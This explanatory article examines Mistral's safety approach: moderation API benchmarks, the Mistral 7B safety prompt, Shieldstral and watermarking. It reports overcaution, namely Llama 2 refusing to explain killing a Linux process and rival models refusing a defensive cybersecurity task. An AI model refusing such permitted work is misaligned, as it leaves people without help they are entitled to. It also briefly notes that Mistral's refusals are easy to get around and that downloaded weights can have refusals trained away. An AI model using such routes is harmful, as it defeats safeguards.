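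OpenAI reports that its current model is more accurate across forty languages than the previous one, but this claim is also hard to use because a classifier can improve a great deal in a language and still perform poorly in it.

*A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, an outside test from May 2025, used 630 online comments in Moroccan Arabic, about half of them toxic. The test included Mistral's 2024 model.

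| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typica.ai's classifier | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, a general-purpose model | 0.659 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.652 |
| Mistral's 2024 model | 0.649 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. OpenAI and Mistral differed by only about two comments. Both caught roughly 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Claude caught 94% of the toxic comments, but only by also flagging many harmless ones.

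Typica.ai's classifier also won a comparison run by its own maker. Hicham Assoudi, who wrote the paper, founded the company, and the company supplied some of the labels in the test set. It also labeled the Moroccan comments used to train the classifier, so the classifier probably learned the same standard for what counts as toxic. Assoudi also deleted all Latin letters and punctuation from the comments. Moroccans often mix French words into their writing, so this may have removed clues that the general-purpose systems could have used.

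The low recall of Mistral and OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because they did equally badly and Assoudi had no obvious reason to favor either. But differences in definition may explain part of it. Both missed a comment that called someone "neither a man nor a woman" and cursed whoever had raised him. OpenAI's harassment category covers abuse of any target, so its miss looks like a real error. Mistral's hate category requires hostility based on a protected characteristic, and it is debatable whether this insult qualifies. Many ordinary insults clearly don't, and Mistral has no other category for them.

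The test does not refute Mistral's claim about Arabic, because the launch post lists the language without mentioning dialects. Moroccan Arabic differs so much from the standard written language that speakers from other Arab countries often struggle to follow it. A classifier could do well on news articles in standard Arabic and badly on these comments. But people mostly write to one another online in dialect, so a developer who runs a forum in Morocco can't rely on Mistral's listing of Arabic as evidence that the service will work there.

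## How much safety work Mistral leaves to developers

Outsiders sometimes call Mistral's approach to safety "light-touch", meaning that the company releases models with few built-in restrictions and offers developers separate, optional safety tools. Mistral doesn't use the label. In its launch post for the Moderation API, the company called its approach "pragmatic" and stressed "system level guardrails" around the model.

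Mistral's practice of leaving safety work to developers goes back to Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from 2023. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes two optional safeguards for developers, a safety prompt and a method for moderating text with the model itself.

### The safety prompt and its cost

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. Mistral's four-sentence safety prompt told the model to be useful but to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With the prompt in place, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in the company's test. Jiang and colleagues did not report how many it declined without the prompt, so the prompt's effect is unclear.

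They did measure what it cost in helpfulness, using MT-Bench, a set of questions on which a stronger language model grades the answers out of 10:

| System prompt used with Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.84 |
| Mistral's safety prompt | 6.58 |
| The safety prompt for Meta's Llama 2 | 6.38 |

Mistral's prompt lowered the score by about 4% and Meta's by about 7%. Both drops are much larger than the variation between runs.

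The paper also gives an example, chosen by Mistral, of a safety prompt making a model less helpful. When asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, Mistral 7B gave the right command even with its safety prompt on. Llama 2, with its own safety prompt, refused on the grounds that it would be unethical to harm a process. Both models answered correctly without the prompts.

### Moderation by the model itself

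Jiang and colleagues also wrote a prompt that made Mistral 7B classify a user's message or its own reply. The model could label the text acceptable or put it in one of three groups: illegal activities; hateful, harassing or violent content; and unqualified advice, for instance on legal, medical or financial matters.

Mistral reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. This means that 99.4% of the prompts the model passed were acceptable, and that it passed 95.6% of the acceptable prompts.

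The test set had equal numbers of acceptable and harmful prompts, so the figures can be converted to the usual definitions. For every 1,000 prompts of each kind, the model passed 956 acceptable ones and about 6 harmful ones. It therefore caught 99.4% of the harmful prompts, with a false positive rate of 4.4%, and about 96% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of a service's messages were harmful, the same error rates would make about 19% of flags correct.

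These results look better than those Mistral has published for the Moderation API, but the tests differ. The 2023 test set mixed "adversarial" prompts with standard ones, and the two kinds may be easy to tell apart. The API has to classify text correctly in each of its categories separately.

The 2024 service kept the group for unqualified advice but split it into health, financial and law categories. In 2023, the model classified text and users decided which categories to filter, much as developers now decide what to do when the service flags text.

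### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Acceptable content depends on the application. As Mistral AI argued when it released Shieldstral, the same text can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. A company that trains one set of refusals into its model has to treat that text the same way in both. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, similarly argued in 2023 that the EU's AI Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models.

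Refusals can also get in the way of useful work. Mistral made this point in October 2026, when it announced Mistral Large 4, its largest model. In one cybersecurity test, a model must trigger a real flaw in an open-source program and then fix it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a refusal during an attack could be damaging.

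But attackers need the same skill. Mistral argues that attackers already trick closed models into helping them, so refusals mostly hold back defenders. That is plausible for skilled attackers but less so for the many people who would give up after a refusal.

Mistral acted as if restrictions had some value. While preparing to release the model's weights, it gave vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation", which implies that the public preview had more.

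### The case against

The Moderation API is optional, so a developer in a hurry may never call it. The classifier is hosted, so it also can't screen text from a downloaded model unless the user calls it, and anyone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to do so.

Tests of Mistral's 2024 models give some idea of how much the default matters. The *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades systems on how often they give unacceptable replies to English prompts from users with malicious or vulnerable intent.

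| System | Grade |
|---|---|
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, API alone | Fair |
| The same two models with output moderation | Good |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Good |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | Very Good |

MLCommons graded Mistral Large with output moderation "Very Good" in French. On the MLCommons scale, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as a reference system made up of two of the safest small open models, and "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many.

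Both sides can cite these results. Moderation raised the grades of both Mistral models, as Mistral would predict. But Google's small model did better with no separate moderation, and a developer who used Mistral's API without moderation got the worse grade.

The grades also don't measure how often moderation blocks acceptable replies, because the benchmark counts only unacceptable ones. A system that refused every request would get the top grade. Part of the improvement may have come from blocking medical, legal or financial advice, which MLCommons counts as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer. MLCommons does not name the moderation tool, though it was probably Mistral's own.

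Mistral's newer models seem to have stronger built-in refusals. In a small test from May 2026, *Hannibal Mistral* found that a Mistral model from December 2025 refused 77% of 30 harmful prompts, while two newer ones refused 93% to 97%, about the same as other companies' models. It also found that users could still get around the Mistral models' refusals much more easily than those of other companies' models. For direct requests, at least, "few built-in restrictions" is therefore a less accurate description than it was in 2023.

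Other assessments are less favorable. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* places Mistral Large 3 last of 14 models, with a score of 48 out of 100. That index averages four measures based partly on the AI Act and European human rights law, so it covers much more than refusals. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that an Estonian language institute judged all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers. Developers can't fix that problem with the Moderation API, which has no category for misinformation.

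Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index in December, describes tests of open-weight models run locally without safety classifiers, including any their makers recommend. Closed models were tested through their makers' own services, with any filters those include. This is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, because a motivated attacker would leave the classifiers off, but it is less useful to a bank that plans to run a moderated chatbot.

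Built-in refusals do not fully prevent misuse of downloaded models either, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. But that takes some effort and skill, unlike leaving out an optional classifier, so built-in refusals still reduce casual misuse.

### Mistral's safety commitments

Critics also say Mistral has made too few safety commitments as a company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, ranked Mistral last of nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its panel of seven experts gave Mistral an F overall, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. xAI and DeepSeek also got an F, and the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic.

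The institute recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It also criticized Mistral's leadership for playing down the risks of the most advanced AI. Five companies answered the institute's survey, but Mistral did not.

Much of the index concerns catastrophic risk, governance and transparency, so a low grade does not mean that the Moderation API works badly. Those subjects matter little to a developer choosing a filter for a shopping chatbot. They matter more if Mistral's models become powerful enough to compete with those of the leading American companies, as Mistral intends. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, two months before the release of Shieldstral.

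Mensch disputes the idea that Mistral's rivals are more careful. In September 2026, a day after OpenAI canceled the release of a model that had failed its safety standards, he called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, also reported his view that companies need systems to contain AI agents, and that Mistral supplies its business customers with tools to monitor theirs. This approach extends the idea of system-level guardrails to agents. It is reasonable for those customers, but it does not help with people who download a model and run it on their own.

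### Shieldstral: rules written by the developer

Shieldstral, the policy-adaptive classifier that Mistral released in August 2026, addresses some of these objections. It has three billion parameters and open weights, and it runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

Each request to Shieldstral contains an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the text or image to judge. The score comes from the logits for "yes" and "no". Suppose that a user praises a plan to set a house on fire while the people inside are asleep. With invented logits, two questions about this message might give:

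| Question | "Yes" logit | "No" logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this text encourage physical violence? | 4 | 1 | e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95 |
| Does this text encourage theft? | 0 | 3 | e⁰ / (e⁰ + e³) = 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the message counts as breaking a rule against violence but not one against theft. A classifier that only recognized unpleasant text would give it high scores for both.

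To teach Shieldstral this distinction, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. They then trained it to answer "yes" when asked about the broken rule and "no" when asked about the similar one. On a set of unfamiliar policies, a version trained only on public datasets caught 46% of violations. Adding the rewritten texts raised this to 95% but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. Mistral then merged several versions of the model, which raised precision to 92% but lowered the share of violations caught to 86%.

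The main rival in the company's tests was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight classifier with 20 billion parameters:

| Test | Shieldstral | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety benchmarks, average F1 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Unfamiliar policies, F1 | 91.3% | 94.1% |

Equal results from a model almost seven times smaller are impressive, especially as OpenAI's model writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes it slower. Mistral designed the test of unfamiliar policies, but its own model lost, so there is little reason to suspect that it rigged the comparison. A larger concern is that the test may not resemble real moderation. Language models wrote the texts, and Mistral chose categories that do not overlap, whereas a forum's actual rules are usually vaguer.

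Llama Guard 4 did poorly on many of the unfamiliar policies. However, Calvi and colleagues treated it as a classifier with fixed categories, even though developers can edit them, so their results may underestimate how well it can apply a custom policy.

Shieldstral's published F1 scores on users' messages were 91.4% in English, 85.6% in French, 77.9% in Arabic and only 55.5% in Indonesian. These scores at least show developers which languages need extra care, unlike the Moderation API's list of eleven languages.

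The tests compared Shieldstral with ten rival models, but not with the Moderation API or OpenAI's moderation endpoint. There is therefore no published evidence on whether a developer who switched from the 2026 model to Shieldstral would catch more harmful text.

Shieldstral lets developers write their own rules instead of relying on a fixed list. They can write a rule against insults of any kind, which the Moderation API lacks. They can also write one against misinformation, though a small model will often lack the information needed to judge whether a claim is true. Developers can run Shieldstral alongside a downloaded model, so they no longer have to send private messages to Mistral to have them checked.

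In return, developers take on the extra work of writing and testing the questions and choosing thresholds. Each question produces one score, so replacing all eleven of the API's categories would take eleven questions per message. The problem of defaults also remains, because Shieldstral has no effect until someone installs it.

### Marking AI-generated content

Mistral divided the work in a similar way when it began marking its models' output on December 2, 2026. It watermarks text with a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which readers can't see but a detector can find. Files such as PDFs can also carry signed metadata that identifies them as AI-generated.

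Marking is always on in Vibe, Mistral's own assistant, but developers who use the API have to request it in each call. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, this is because some organizations building their own AI systems may prefer a different marking tool. Customers who host the models themselves can also use the marks, but they have to set up the secret watermarking keys and sign files with their own certificate.

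The watermark appears to work well when it is on. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports a detection rate of 91% to 95%, with one in a thousand unmarked texts wrongly flagged. The watermark works less well on short texts and after heavy rewording or translation.

The law puts more pressure on developers to mark AI output than to moderate it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*, a transition period in the AI Act ended on December 2, after which older generative systems also had to mark their output in machine-readable form. A company that sells a chatbot built on Mistral's API probably has to make sure itself that the chatbot's output is marked.

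Mistral leaves marking off by default, whereas Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes marking that applies to supported models in its API as well as its apps. Mistral's choice avoids duplicate marks for developers who have their own system, but output from developers who overlook the setting goes out unmarked. This mostly affects readers, who have no say in the setting. A developer whose chatbot insults customers will soon hear about it and may add a classifier, but few readers will complain about a missing watermark, because they couldn't have seen it anyway.
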